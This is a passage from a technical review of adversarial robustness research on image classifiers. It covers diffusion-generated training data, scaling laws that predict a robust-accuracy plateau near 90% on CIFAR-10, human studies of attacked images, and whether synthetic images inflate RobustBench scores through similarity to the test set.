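Another way to reduce the computation needed is to make each generated image more useful. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022) found that the images that help a classifier most need not follow the distribution of real images.

Their theory uses the Gaussian model of 2018, here with class means μ and −μ. The generator places its classes around cμ and −cμ with the same amount of noise. At c = 1 it reproduces the real distribution, and at c > 1 its classes lie further apart than the real ones. With n labeled examples and d dimensions, and under conditions on the noise and dimension, the number of generated examples that guarantees a robust error of at most 0.1% is

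$$\tilde n\;\ge\;\frac{288}{c}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{nd}$$

At c = 1, this is the bound Carmon and colleagues proved for unlabeled examples. Doubling c halves the number of examples required, because each example has twice the signal for the same noise and only the direction of the estimated mean matters.

This advantage shrinks when examples are plentiful, so the theory is most useful to someone who can generate only a few images. In simulations, raising c from 1 to 1.5 increased robust accuracy from 65.57% to 76.03% with the smaller of two sample sizes, but only from 82.39% to 83.43% with the larger.

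To apply the idea to photographs, Ouyang and colleagues guide the diffusion model while it generates a batch. At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise in the current image xₜ. The method adds a second term to this prediction ε_θ:

$$\Delta x_t=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell_{\text{contrast}}$$

The contrastive loss ℓ compares images using features from a separate network. It is low when an image resembles a chosen partner and differs from the other images in the batch, so the extra term pushes the images apart, with a strength set by the weight λ. The simplest version of this loss also separates images of the same class, while another focuses on separating similar images that probably belong to different classes. Neither version requires retraining the diffusion model.

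They tested the method with DDPM and with DDIM, a faster way of sampling from the same kind of model. These are the results for a WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack:

| Generated images | DDIM | DDIM, guided | DDPM | DDPM, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.29% | 56.60% | 56.30% | 56.18% |
| 200,000 | 57.83% | 58.24% | 58.28% | 58.62% |
| 1 million | 59.85% | 59.99% | 59.03% | 59.74% |

Guidance raised robust accuracy in five of the six comparisons, by 0.14 to 0.71 points, and lowered it slightly in the sixth. The standard deviations over three runs were between 0.06 and 0.28 points, so several of these gains could be due to chance. The largest gain came with a loss of 0.56 points in clean accuracy. On a traffic-sign dataset, ordinary DDPM images added 10 points, and guidance added another 0.26.

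Generating more images had a much larger effect. Going from 50,000 to 200,000 unguided images added 1.5 points with DDIM and 2.0 with DDPM. Guidance might still be worthwhile where generation takes a lot of compute, such as for large images, but these experiments used small ones.

Selecting images after generation hasn't shown a large benefit either. Sehwag and colleagues gained only about half a point by choosing the most realistic images. Wang and colleagues kept the top fifth for their one-million set but didn't compare it with a random million. Their unfiltered set of five million gave higher robust accuracy, so filtering isn't necessary when there are enough images.

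### The diffusion model's features as a training signal

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses a diffusion model's internal features to guide the classifier directly, whereas training on generated images uses only the model's output. The model computes these features when it removes noise from a photograph, and they have to reflect the image's content despite the noise.

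An earlier proposal, *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), uses no adversarial training and trains only a small classification head on the features of a frozen diffusion model. One version appeared to reach 46.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. But it adds random noise to each input at test time, which can make attacks that rely on single gradients fail. When Huang and colleagues used an attack that averages gradients over many random draws of the noise, robust accuracy fell to 17.3%. They also found that frozen features with fixed noise withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary classifier did, but were not competitive with adversarial training.

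Huang and colleagues therefore keep adversarial training and add a second objective:

1. They add a little noise to the clean image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model, and take the features d(xₜ) from the middle of that network.
2. The classifier processes the attacked image x + δ and produces its own features h(x + δ).
3. A small three-layer network p converts the classifier's features into the format of the diffusion features.
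4. Training rewards similarity between the two.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}-\lambda\,\cos\!\big(p(h(x+\delta)),\,d(x_t)\big)$$

The first term is the usual adversarial loss, here TRADES. The second term, weighted by λ = 1.2, is the cosine similarity between the classifier's features and the target features, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Because the target comes from the clean image and the classifier's features come from the attacked one, the second term also trains the classifier to produce features that change less under attack.

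On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model is the same EDM that generates the images, so it needs no further training. Computing its features makes training about 4% slower. At test time, only the classifier runs, so inference is no slower.

The table compares networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, with and without the diffusion features. The last column shows results for a kind of attack the networks were not trained against. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

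| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% | 62.28% → 66.10% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% | 66.70% → 69.19% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% | 70.25% → 71.77% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% | 72.00% → 73.68% |

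Both clean and robust accuracy improved in every row. The standard deviations over three runs with the features were at most 0.2 points for the ℓ∞ attack, so the gains are larger than the usual variation between runs. The gains were larger still under the ℓ2 attack, which the networks were not trained against. With the features, the transformer reached 72.03%, which exceeds the 70.69% of Wang and colleagues, but it had already reached 71.31% without them. On CIFAR-100, the features added 0.55 points for a WRN-28-10 and 0.91 for the transformer. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, they added 2.08 and 0.65 points for two networks that started from strong pretrained models.

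The benefit shrank as the number of generated images grew, from 2.44 points with none to 0.55 with 20 million. The networks and training lengths differ between these rows, but the trend suggests that the features and the images provide some of the same information. With one million images, training twice as long without the features gave 63.96%, almost as much as adding them, but it took twice the computation and raised clean accuracy much less.

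Several controls suggest that diffusion features are unusually suitable. Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of network to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise, and used its features as the target. Robust accuracy with one million images fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% without any target, so noisy inputs alone are not enough. On ImageNet, they tried features from DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, three widely used pretrained image models. Training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even when they reduced λ to 0.1.

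Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator, gave 63.60%, barely different from the baseline, though accuracy under the ℓ2 attack rose by 2 points. The model trained on CIFAR-10 itself worked better, at 64.09%. Varying the amount of noise across a tenfold range made little difference, with results between 63.91% and 64.30%.

Huang and colleagues also counted how many principal components, the directions in which the classifier's features vary most, a WRN-28-10 needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. The number was 14 with plain adversarial training, 11 with generated images added, 42 with diffusion features added instead, and 15 with both. They conclude that the generated images concentrate information in fewer directions and the diffusion features spread it over more, so the two methods do different things. The shrinking gains in accuracy suggest that they also overlap.

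Based on this analysis, Huang and colleagues question whether image quality is the main reason generated images help. They cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, which might let a network learn simpler features. They didn't test this explanation, and the FID experiments only partly support it. A million EDM images added 9 points to a WRN-28-10. Crude five-step samples were enough for 3.4 of those points, but the other 5.6 required better images.

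## 2024: scaling laws and the limit set by ambiguous images

Wang and colleagues set the 2023 record with a large network, 50 million generated images and long training, but they had no systematic way to divide computation between a bigger network and more images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for one in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and training data. They used the laws to train a more robust network and to estimate how far robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could rise with more computation.

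### The training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues did 238 training runs. To fit the laws, they trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality, using seven sets of images. Five sets came from EDM, the diffusion model used for the 2023 record, run with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 denoising steps, and two came from newer generators. FID, where lower is better, ranged from 35.54 for the five-step images to 1.65 for the best set.

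These runs used each image about once and included no original CIFAR-10 photographs. Runs with more images therefore also trained for longer, so the laws can't separate the benefit of new images from that of more training. The other settings followed Wang and colleagues. The laws are based on accuracies under a 40-step PGD attack, which is faster than AutoAttack but gives accuracies about one point higher.

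### The fitted law

The main law has three terms:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a floor that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited images. The form comes from a 2022 study of language models. The new element is image quality, which enters the last two terms:

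$$B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta},\qquad E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\varepsilon}$$

The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Here ε is a fitted exponent, not the perturbation limit.

Worse images raise the floor because ε is positive. They also reduce B' because ζ is negative, so there is less to gain from adding more of them. As FID rises from 0 to 6.79, the floor rises from 0.48 to 0.67 and B' falls from 9.89 to 5.57.

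The most robust network in the paper offers a test of the law, since it was larger than any used in the fit. It had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with an average FID of about 1.75. The constants give:

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 6.69 / 366,000,000^0.24 | 0.059 |
| Number of images | 7.45 / 500,000,000^0.23 | 0.074 |
| Floor | 0.48 × 2.75^0.16 | 0.564 |
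| Predicted loss | | 0.698 |

Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to accuracy using a straight line fitted to their own results, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. The line gives 73.5% under PGD, or about 72.5% under AutoAttack. The measured AutoAttack accuracy was 73.71%, about a point higher. The test is imperfect because this network also trained on original photographs and saw many of the generated images twice.

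The floor makes up about four fifths of the predicted loss. A bigger network and more images can only reduce the remaining fifth.

The law also predicted the results for two sets of images that were not used to fit it. It failed on the worst set, which had an FID of 35.54. A more complicated version, in which poor images stop helping sooner, covers all seven sets and leads to similar conclusions.

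### Why better images call for more of them

Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic additions and multiplications. These networks need about 7,822·N·D FLOPs, compared with the usual estimate of 6·N·D for language models. The figure is higher partly because a convolutional network applies each parameter at many positions in the image, so one forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter. Adversarial training also needs the equivalent of 27 forward passes per image, mostly for the ten attack steps, compared with three in ordinary training.

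A fixed budget therefore fixes the product of N and D. The best split is the point where enlarging the network by 1% would lower the loss by as much as adding 1% more images:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

With poor images, B' is small, so adding images does little and computation is better used on a larger network. Better images raise B', which favours training a smaller network on more images. According to the fitted constants, improving FID from 6.79 to 1.65 cuts the best network size almost in half and nearly doubles the best number of images for the same computation.

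A simpler analysis that tracks only the lowest loss at each level of computation shows the same shift. With the worst images, the best way to use ten times as much computation was to make the network 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as many images. With images of FID 1.76, it was to make the network 3.6 times as large and use 2.7 times as many images. The theory of Xing and colleagues would predict this shift.

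### Matching and beating the 2023 record

The 2023 record network was too large for its training data under every version of the scaling law. Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robust accuracy with 20% less training computation. They then trained a network less than a third of its size with the same computation, which allowed more than three times as many training images.

| Network | Parameters | Images, counting repeats | Training computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
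|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, 2023 record | 267 million | 100 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The largest network, usually described as reaching 74%, was trained on 300 million different generated images from the three best generators, with one original photograph for every seven generated images. It gained 3 points over the 2023 record. Roughly 0.9 points came from dividing the same amount of computation better, and the other 2.1 came from using about seven times as much computation. The better division also makes predictions faster, because it uses a smaller network that needs fewer operations for each one.

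Another network trained on 300 million generated images and no original photographs at all, and still reached 71.7%.

AutoAttack probably doesn't overstate these results by much. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) applied a longer series of attacks to earlier networks of this kind. Robust accuracy fell from 71.10% to 71.00% for one network and from 70.70% to 70.57% for the 2023 record network.

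### The predicted plateau

With unlimited computation and perfect images (an FID of 0), the loss falls to 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8% on the straight line. This is the plateau near 90%, but no existing generator produces perfect images. With the best images in the study, robust accuracy levels off at about 84% by the same calculation.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect images. That is roughly 700 million times the computation used for their best network, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. The fitted constants imply a network of about 3 trillion parameters and 45 trillion images, with a predicted accuracy of 88.7%.

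These figures lie far outside the data. The runs behind the main law used between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a factor of about a thousand, and the estimate extends the curve by a further factor of 4 billion. The estimate is also very sensitive to the chosen target, because halving the distance to the plateau takes about 370 times as much computation. The prediction is one point below the plateau at 10³⁰ FLOPs and two points below at about 3 × 10²⁷.

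The predicted plateau depends on the choice of formula. The main law includes a floor on the loss, so it must level off, while the simpler analysis fits a power law with no floor. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, with images of FID 1.76, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 and the main law 0.61, which convert to robust accuracies of about 88% and 80%. The power law's prediction is below the main law's floor of 0.56 for these images, so the runs can't establish that robust accuracy stops improving at any particular level.

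If there is a floor, its value is uncertain too. The more complicated version of the law gives 0.52, which corresponds to 87% instead of 90%. The conversion also extends the straight line well beyond the results it was fitted to, from about 71% to 90%. A generator that copied its training set would also have an FID close to 0.

Within the measured range, robust accuracy rises slowly with computation, and there is no evidence that the methods of 2024 could close the gap at an affordable scale. This conclusion is more reliable than either number.

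### A parallel study and later evidence

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion from 320 CIFAR-10 networks. The two studies share an author, so they aren't fully independent. Debenedetti's group varied the network, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and trained either without generated images or with the one million DDPM images that Gowal and colleagues had published. They then fitted a curve through the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation:

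$$\text{accuracy}=C\cdot(\text{FLOPs})^{0.01}$$

The exponent is so small that ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. This fit has an R² of 0.76, which makes it looser than the later one.

This curve describes one set of methods and doesn't limit what others can achieve. The best network in the study reached 60.14%, and the curve predicts about 61% for the study's largest training setup. The 2023 record used five times as much computation as that setup and reached 70.69%. The record run also had better images and far more of them, and the formula includes neither factor. However, Debenedetti and colleagues found that generated images, the loss and network size were the best predictors of robust accuracy, and that networks trained with generated images gained more from additional computation.

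Part of the difference is also unexplained. They measured only 59.92% with the same setup that had given Gowal and colleagues 63.58%, despite carefully checking their code and settings, and suspect that the published methods depend on small details of training. If so, the constants of any scaling law may also depend on these details.

More recent work provides only indirect evidence about the laws. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable robustness, repeats the plateau and the 10³⁰ estimate but doesn't test them. The constants come from Wide ResNets alone, and other networks may follow a different curve. For example, the vision transformer that Huang and colleagues used as a baseline scored 0.6 points higher than the WRN-70-16 of 2023 with the same number of epochs and generated images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that each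 tenfold increase in parameters lowered attack success by about 13 points across a range of vision models. However, it used perturbations such as random noise and geometric masks, which are very different from a worst-case search within a small limit.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

To find out why the law levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether people could still recognize the attacked images. They took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack and showed the attacked versions to three members of their own research group. The participants assigned each image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high, with no time limit. They then classified the clean versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

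On average, the three people got about 64% of the attacked images right. Assuming they would also have recognized all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 got 44% right, which gives 85.31% under the same assumption.

Some attacked images clearly looked like a different class. In one example, people mistook an altered horse for another animal. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four participants (three people and GPT-4) named its original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The network and most of the people made the same mistake on 39% of the 727 invalid images. The rest showed no clear object.

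The often-quoted figure of one tenth thus refers to the average human error of 9.5%, while the stricter count of invalid images is 727, or 7.3% of the test set. Even if all 727 are impossible to classify, they account for only slightly more than a quarter of the network's errors. The other 1,902 images it misclassified, or 19% of the test set, were still recognizable by this standard.

The attack didn't cause every human error, either. Accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, which implies that participants also misclassified 11% to 15% of the clean versions, or 300 to 400 images, compared with about 950 errors on the attacked versions. CIFAR-10's photographs are tiny, and *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) reports that human annotators give uncertain labels to more than a third of them.

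The sample was very small, with only three colleagues who knew the purpose of the experiment. Bartoldson et al. published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could add to the estimate. The basic effect is more credible than the exact share, since accuracy fell by at least 21% for every participant. It also fits an earlier finding in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that adversarial images could bias people's choices when they had little time to look. Those images came from attacks on ordinary networks. Attacks on robust networks seem to change what an image shows, so extra time doesn't always help.

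### What the plateau owes to the attack

The standard benchmark assumes that changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels never changes the correct label. The human study suggests that this is false for some CIFAR-10 images. If so, part of the remaining error comes from how the attack is defined, and a smaller perturbation limit would probably raise the maximum achievable robust accuracy.

A network might still recover the original label of an image that misleads people, by detecting traces of the horse that they miss. Failure is unavoidable only where a single image lies within the perturbation limit of two photographs from different classes, because no classifier can then be right about both. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes a related argument using Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier makes because some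 inputs have uncertain labels. The paper proves that the unavoidable error is larger for classification under perturbations. This supports a ceiling below 100%, but not the specific figure of 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues regard the match between the scaling law's 89.8% and the human 90.46% as evidence that invalid images cause the plateau. The match is weaker than it looks:

- The law's figure refers to PGD and the human figure to AutoAttack, a difference of about a point.
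- The attack targeted the network, not the people. An attacker who could aim at human perception might push human accuracy lower.
- The images came from attacks on a network with 74% robust accuracy. Attacks on a network at 90% would produce different images, possibly with a larger invalid share, since people are more easily fooled by attacks on more robust networks.

Training may also contribute to the plateau. The ten-step attack used in training can produce invalid images, such as one labeled "horse" that looks partly like a dog, so the network learns from doubtful labels. Removing these images might improve training, but Bartoldson and colleagues did not try it.

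They proposed removing the 727 invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. But they had looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, so removing them could only raise its score. Another network would need its own list, because AutoAttack creates different images for each network.

The revised scores suggest that robust networks are closer to human performance than the benchmark indicates, but two later studies show that these networks still classify images very differently from people. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including one by Bartoldson and colleagues. For each class, they started from random noise and changed it until the network assigned the class a probability above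 90%. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class.

The images that more robust networks confidently assigned to a class were closer to real photographs, but most still looked like noise to people. This result applies to unusual inputs, because the threshold was 90% confidence and robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on the test images they classify correctly.

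Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026) ran a much larger human study, with 60 participants and robust networks trained on ImageNet. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust networks confidently choose different classes, and asked participants to choose between those two classes. Seventeen other robust networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

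These images were not small changes to photographs, so the study doesn't contradict the finding about invalid images. It shows that a network can become more robust within the benchmark's limit without its class boundaries matching those people would draw.

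## 2025: whether synthetic images resemble the test set too closely

Generated images have taken over the top of the public leaderboard. In early April 2026, the ten highest CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench all relied on them. Six had trained on generated images directly, and four built on a network that had. On CIFAR-100, the same was true of the top six. The table gives the best robust accuracy for each kind of training data, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

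| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Rank | CIFAR-100 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 73.71% | 1 | 42.66% | 1 |
| External photographs, no generated images | 66.56% | 11 | 36.88% | 7 |
| Neither | 58.09% | 38 | 32.52% | 13 |

The CIFAR-10 leader is the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader is still the WRN-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained on EDM images in 2023. It scores 42.67% under AutoAttack, and a later attack found one more error. The networks differ in size and training as well as data, so data alone doesn't explain the differences between rows. For example, the 58.09% entry is a WRN-34-20, which is much smaller than the leader.

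### What counts as extra data

The leaderboard's "extra data" column still doesn't count generated images, so the 73.71% network, trained with 300 million of them, has the same mark as a network that used only the 50,000 original images. This reasoning goes back to Gowal and colleagues, whose generators were "trained solely on the original training set" and so added no new photographs.

RobustBench doesn't seem to apply its extra-data mark consistently. One entry adds a small operator to the leading network after training and appears to have the mark, although the leading network does not.

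A more serious problem arises when the generator is trained on data outside the benchmark. In the Tiny ImageNet experiments of Wang and colleagues, images from a generator trained on the full ImageNet added about five times as much robust accuracy as images from one trained on Tiny ImageNet alone. A column that lists only the classifier's own training images would not distinguish the two resulting networks. A fair comparison requires knowing what data every component was trained on, including the generator and any classifier that labeled or filtered its output.

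### The charge of an information advantage

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that even a generator trained only on the benchmark may inflate the scores. They compared images in feature space and found that large generated sets were significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images were. The test images that benefited most from generated data also had the highest similarity scores. Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, gave robustness comparable to training on all of them.

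Pan and colleagues call this an "implicit information advantage". In their view, the networks effectively train on near-duplicates of the test images, so the leaderboard may overestimate the networks' robustness on new images. They think the similarity arises naturally when a generator produces so many images, and they don't accuse anyone of copying the test set.

If they are right, the problem affects more than a few leaderboard entries, because researchers reuse the same synthetic images. Huang and colleagues, for example, still used the sets that Wang and colleagues released in 2023.

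### More images means closer images

Generated sets resemble the test set more closely partly because they are larger. A test image's nearest neighbour among 50 million images will usually be closer than its nearest neighbour among 50,000, even if both sets contain real photographs. If n images evenly fill a k-dimensional region of feature space, the typical distance to the nearest one is proportional to n^(−1/k). A thousandfold increase in n halves this distance for k = 10 and reduces it by about 30% for k = 20.

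A fair comparison of generated and real images needs sets of equal size. Gowal and colleagues, who considered closeness to the test set a merit, found that DDPM images covered slightly less of the test set than real training images did, so, image for image, they were no closer to it. EDM images are more realistic than DDPM images and might cover more of the test set, but even a perfect generator would only match real images.

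The link between similarity and benefit is also hard to interpret, because a test image with many close neighbours may be easier to defend simply because it is typical, as with a photograph of a car from the side. An experimenter could separate the effect of the neighbours from that of typicality by picking half of the test images at random, deleting their closest generated neighbours, and retraining. Because the split is random, any difference in robust accuracy between the halves would measure the effect of the deleted neighbours.

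Such an effect would be unsurprising, because a classifier probably learns to recognise an unusual frog mostly from training images that resemble it. The score is inflated only if the test images have more close neighbours in the training set than new photographs would.

### The most similar 1%

The significance of the 1% experiment, the most striking of the three results, depends on the size of the full set. If the full set has 50 million images, 1% is 500,000, or 50 for each test image. A near-match would then be unsurprising, because Wang and colleagues came within 2 points of their 50-million result with 500,000 generated images, without choosing them by similarity to the test set. If the full set has a million images, 1% is only 10,000, and a match would be remarkable, because Wang and colleagues gained little more than a point from adding 50,000 generated images.

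The proper control is a random subset of the same size. The comparison should also control for realism, because images close to real test photographs are likely to be good images in general. Sehwag and colleagues used a trained discriminator to estimate how close each of six million DDPM images was to real images, and sorted them into ten equal groups by that estimate. They trained a ResNet-18 on the original images plus one group at a time. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4 points between the groups, although they were looking for realistic images rather than neighbours of particular test images.

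Choosing images by their similarity to the test set also uses information that shouldn't be available in training. The chosen 1% reveals what the test images look like, even without their labels, so the score doesn't measure performance on unseen images. This criticism doesn't apply to the network trained on the full set, because nobody used the test images to generate that set.

### When similarity biases a score

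Whether the full-set scores are inflated depends on whether anything about the test images influenced training. Let h be the finished classifier, and let r(x, y) be 1 if h classifies the image x correctly under every permitted perturbation and 0 otherwise. If the m test images come from the distribution D independently of everything used to produce h, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} r(x_i,y_i)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

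On average, the test score equals the robust accuracy on new images from the same source. This holds however similar the generated images are to the test images, because the generated images would be just as similar to new ones. The score still varies a little by chance, but for a network at 73.71%, the standard error with 10,000 test images is about 0.44 points, far too small to explain a lead of 15 points.

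A generator that saw only the training set preserves this guarantee if the training and test sets are independent. Pan and colleagues' similarity results therefore don't establish inflation without some route by which information about the test images reaches the classifier.

One way information about the test set can leak is through repeated use. Researchers have compared methods on the same 10,000 images for years, and some, including Rice and colleagues, picked checkpoints by test accuracy. Both practices can favour methods that happen to suit these images. But they also affect networks trained without generated images, and picking one checkpoint or generator out of a handful reveals far less about the test set than picking 500,000 images out of 50 million.

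Language models are trained largely on text from the web, where benchmark questions also circulate, so they lack the protection of a closed training set. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training corpus of the language model Olmo 3 for reworded test questions. They found them for 78% of the programming problems in CodeForces. "Near-duplicate" can therefore mean leaked test material in language modelling, but an independently generated image that resembles a test image in work on synthetic images.

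### Near-duplicates within CIFAR

CIFAR's training and test sets are not fully independent. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small network on the training images and used its features to find the nearest training image to each test image. One annotator inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row. A pair counted as a duplicate if both images came from the same camera shot or if it took a second glance to tell them apart.

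| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a duplicate in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Further duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Error of a ResNet-110 on the whole test set | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| Its error on test images duplicated in training | 0% | 2.9% |
| Average rise in error after replacing all duplicates | 0.41 points | 2.73 points |

The replacements were new photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, each checked by hand, and the resulting test sets are called ciFAIR. Only two of the six architectures swapped places in the ranking on CIFAR-10, and the ranking on CIFAR-100 did not change.

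These were ordinary classifiers without any attack, but the counts limit how far duplicates can inflate a robust score. Suppose a network with robust accuracy R classifies every duplicated test image correctly under attack, and let q be the share of such images. Its robust accuracy on the other images is then

$$\frac{R-q}{1-q}$$

For the CIFAR-10 leader, this gives 72.9%, so the duplicates add at most 0.8 points to its score, while its lead over the best network trained without generated or external images is 15.6 points. On CIFAR-100, the leader's score would fall by 5.6 points, from 42.7% to 37.1%. That is more than half of its 10.1-point lead, but duplicates would explain that much of the lead only if they didn't help the other network. They should help both, because both networks trained on the same original photographs.

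The duplicate counts may be too low. Barz and Denzler mention that Recht and colleagues put the share of duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set at 8%, which would raise the limit for the CIFAR-10 leader from 0.8 to 2.3 points. *Watertight Data Splits* (2025), a poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, announces an updated version of ciFAIR that replaces more duplicates.

The number of duplicates depends heavily on the definition. Carmon and colleagues excluded images as copies if their ℓ2 distance from a test image was below 2000/255. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) reports that this rule covers nearly 14 million of the 80 Million Tiny Images. That paper removed only 24,000 images as duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 for CIFAR-100. It discarded every image closer than 3.0, and more distant images only if two measures of visual similarity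 also matched them to a test image. Pan and colleagues' claim about near-duplicates has the same problem, since images that are close in feature space need not show the same scene.

Removing duplicates doesn't always change much. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which pretrained image classifiers on 300 million photographs, compared test results with and without near-duplicates and found almost no difference.

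Deleting external copies of test photographs removes a leak, but deleting every generated image close to a test image would leave gaps in the training data around the test images and not around new photographs. The test score would then probably underestimate accuracy on new photographs.

### Copies made by the generator

A diffusion model can also reproduce its training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training set, and generated about a million images in total. These included copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the set.

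Finding these copies took a special measure of distance. When Carlini and colleagues simply looked for very small pixel differences, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many photographs without copying any. They therefore compared the distance between a generated image x̂ and a training image x with the distances to S, the 50 training images nearest to x̂:

$$\ell(\hat x,x;S)=\frac{\ell_2(\hat x,x)}{0.5\;\mathbb{E}_{y\in S}\big[\ell_2(\hat x,y)\big]}$$

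A low value means x̂ is unusually close to one particular photograph. One generated image of the sky lay 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close. A true copy lay 0.07 from its original, with almost all other training images more than 0.2 away. Other measures, including distance in CLIP's feature space, didn't reliably identify copies on CIFAR-10, so high similarity in feature space is weak evidence of duplication.

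Copied training images reveal something about the test set only if they have near-duplicates there. If the 2.5% were a random sample of the training set, it would include near-duplicates of about 7 of the 286 duplicated test images, or 0.07% of the test set. The real number could be higher, because a set of 50 million images offers more chances for copying than one million, and because copying isn't random. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that different models copied almost the same images, which suggests that some photographs are easier to memorize than others.

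Each model in this experiment trained on only 25,000 images, and smaller training sets can encourage memorization. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) instead searches for memorized images in a single CIFAR-10 model trained on the full dataset. In either case, the classifier already trains on the original photographs, so a copy only repeats an image it already has.

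### Tests that could settle the question

The most direct test is to attack the same networks on new photographs from the same source. If training on generated images inflates the scores, networks trained that way should show a larger drop in robust accuracy on the new photographs than networks trained without generated images. An equal drop would suggest that the new photographs are harder. Recht and colleagues sampled such a test set for CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images before that dataset was withdrawn. Even with 2,000 images, the standard error of a network's robust accuracy would be about one point, small enough to detect a large change in a 15-point lead.

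It is unclear whether anyone has published this comparison for networks trained on generated images. The nearest substitute is *OODRobustBench*, which measured 706 robust models on shifted images and under unfamiliar attacks. Robust accuracy fell severely, but models that did better on the standard test also tended to do better under these shifts, and the relationship was roughly linear. This is some evidence against a large artifact. A group of models could still fall below a strong overall trend, so one would have to check whether networks trained on generated images do worse under these shifts than their standard scores predict.

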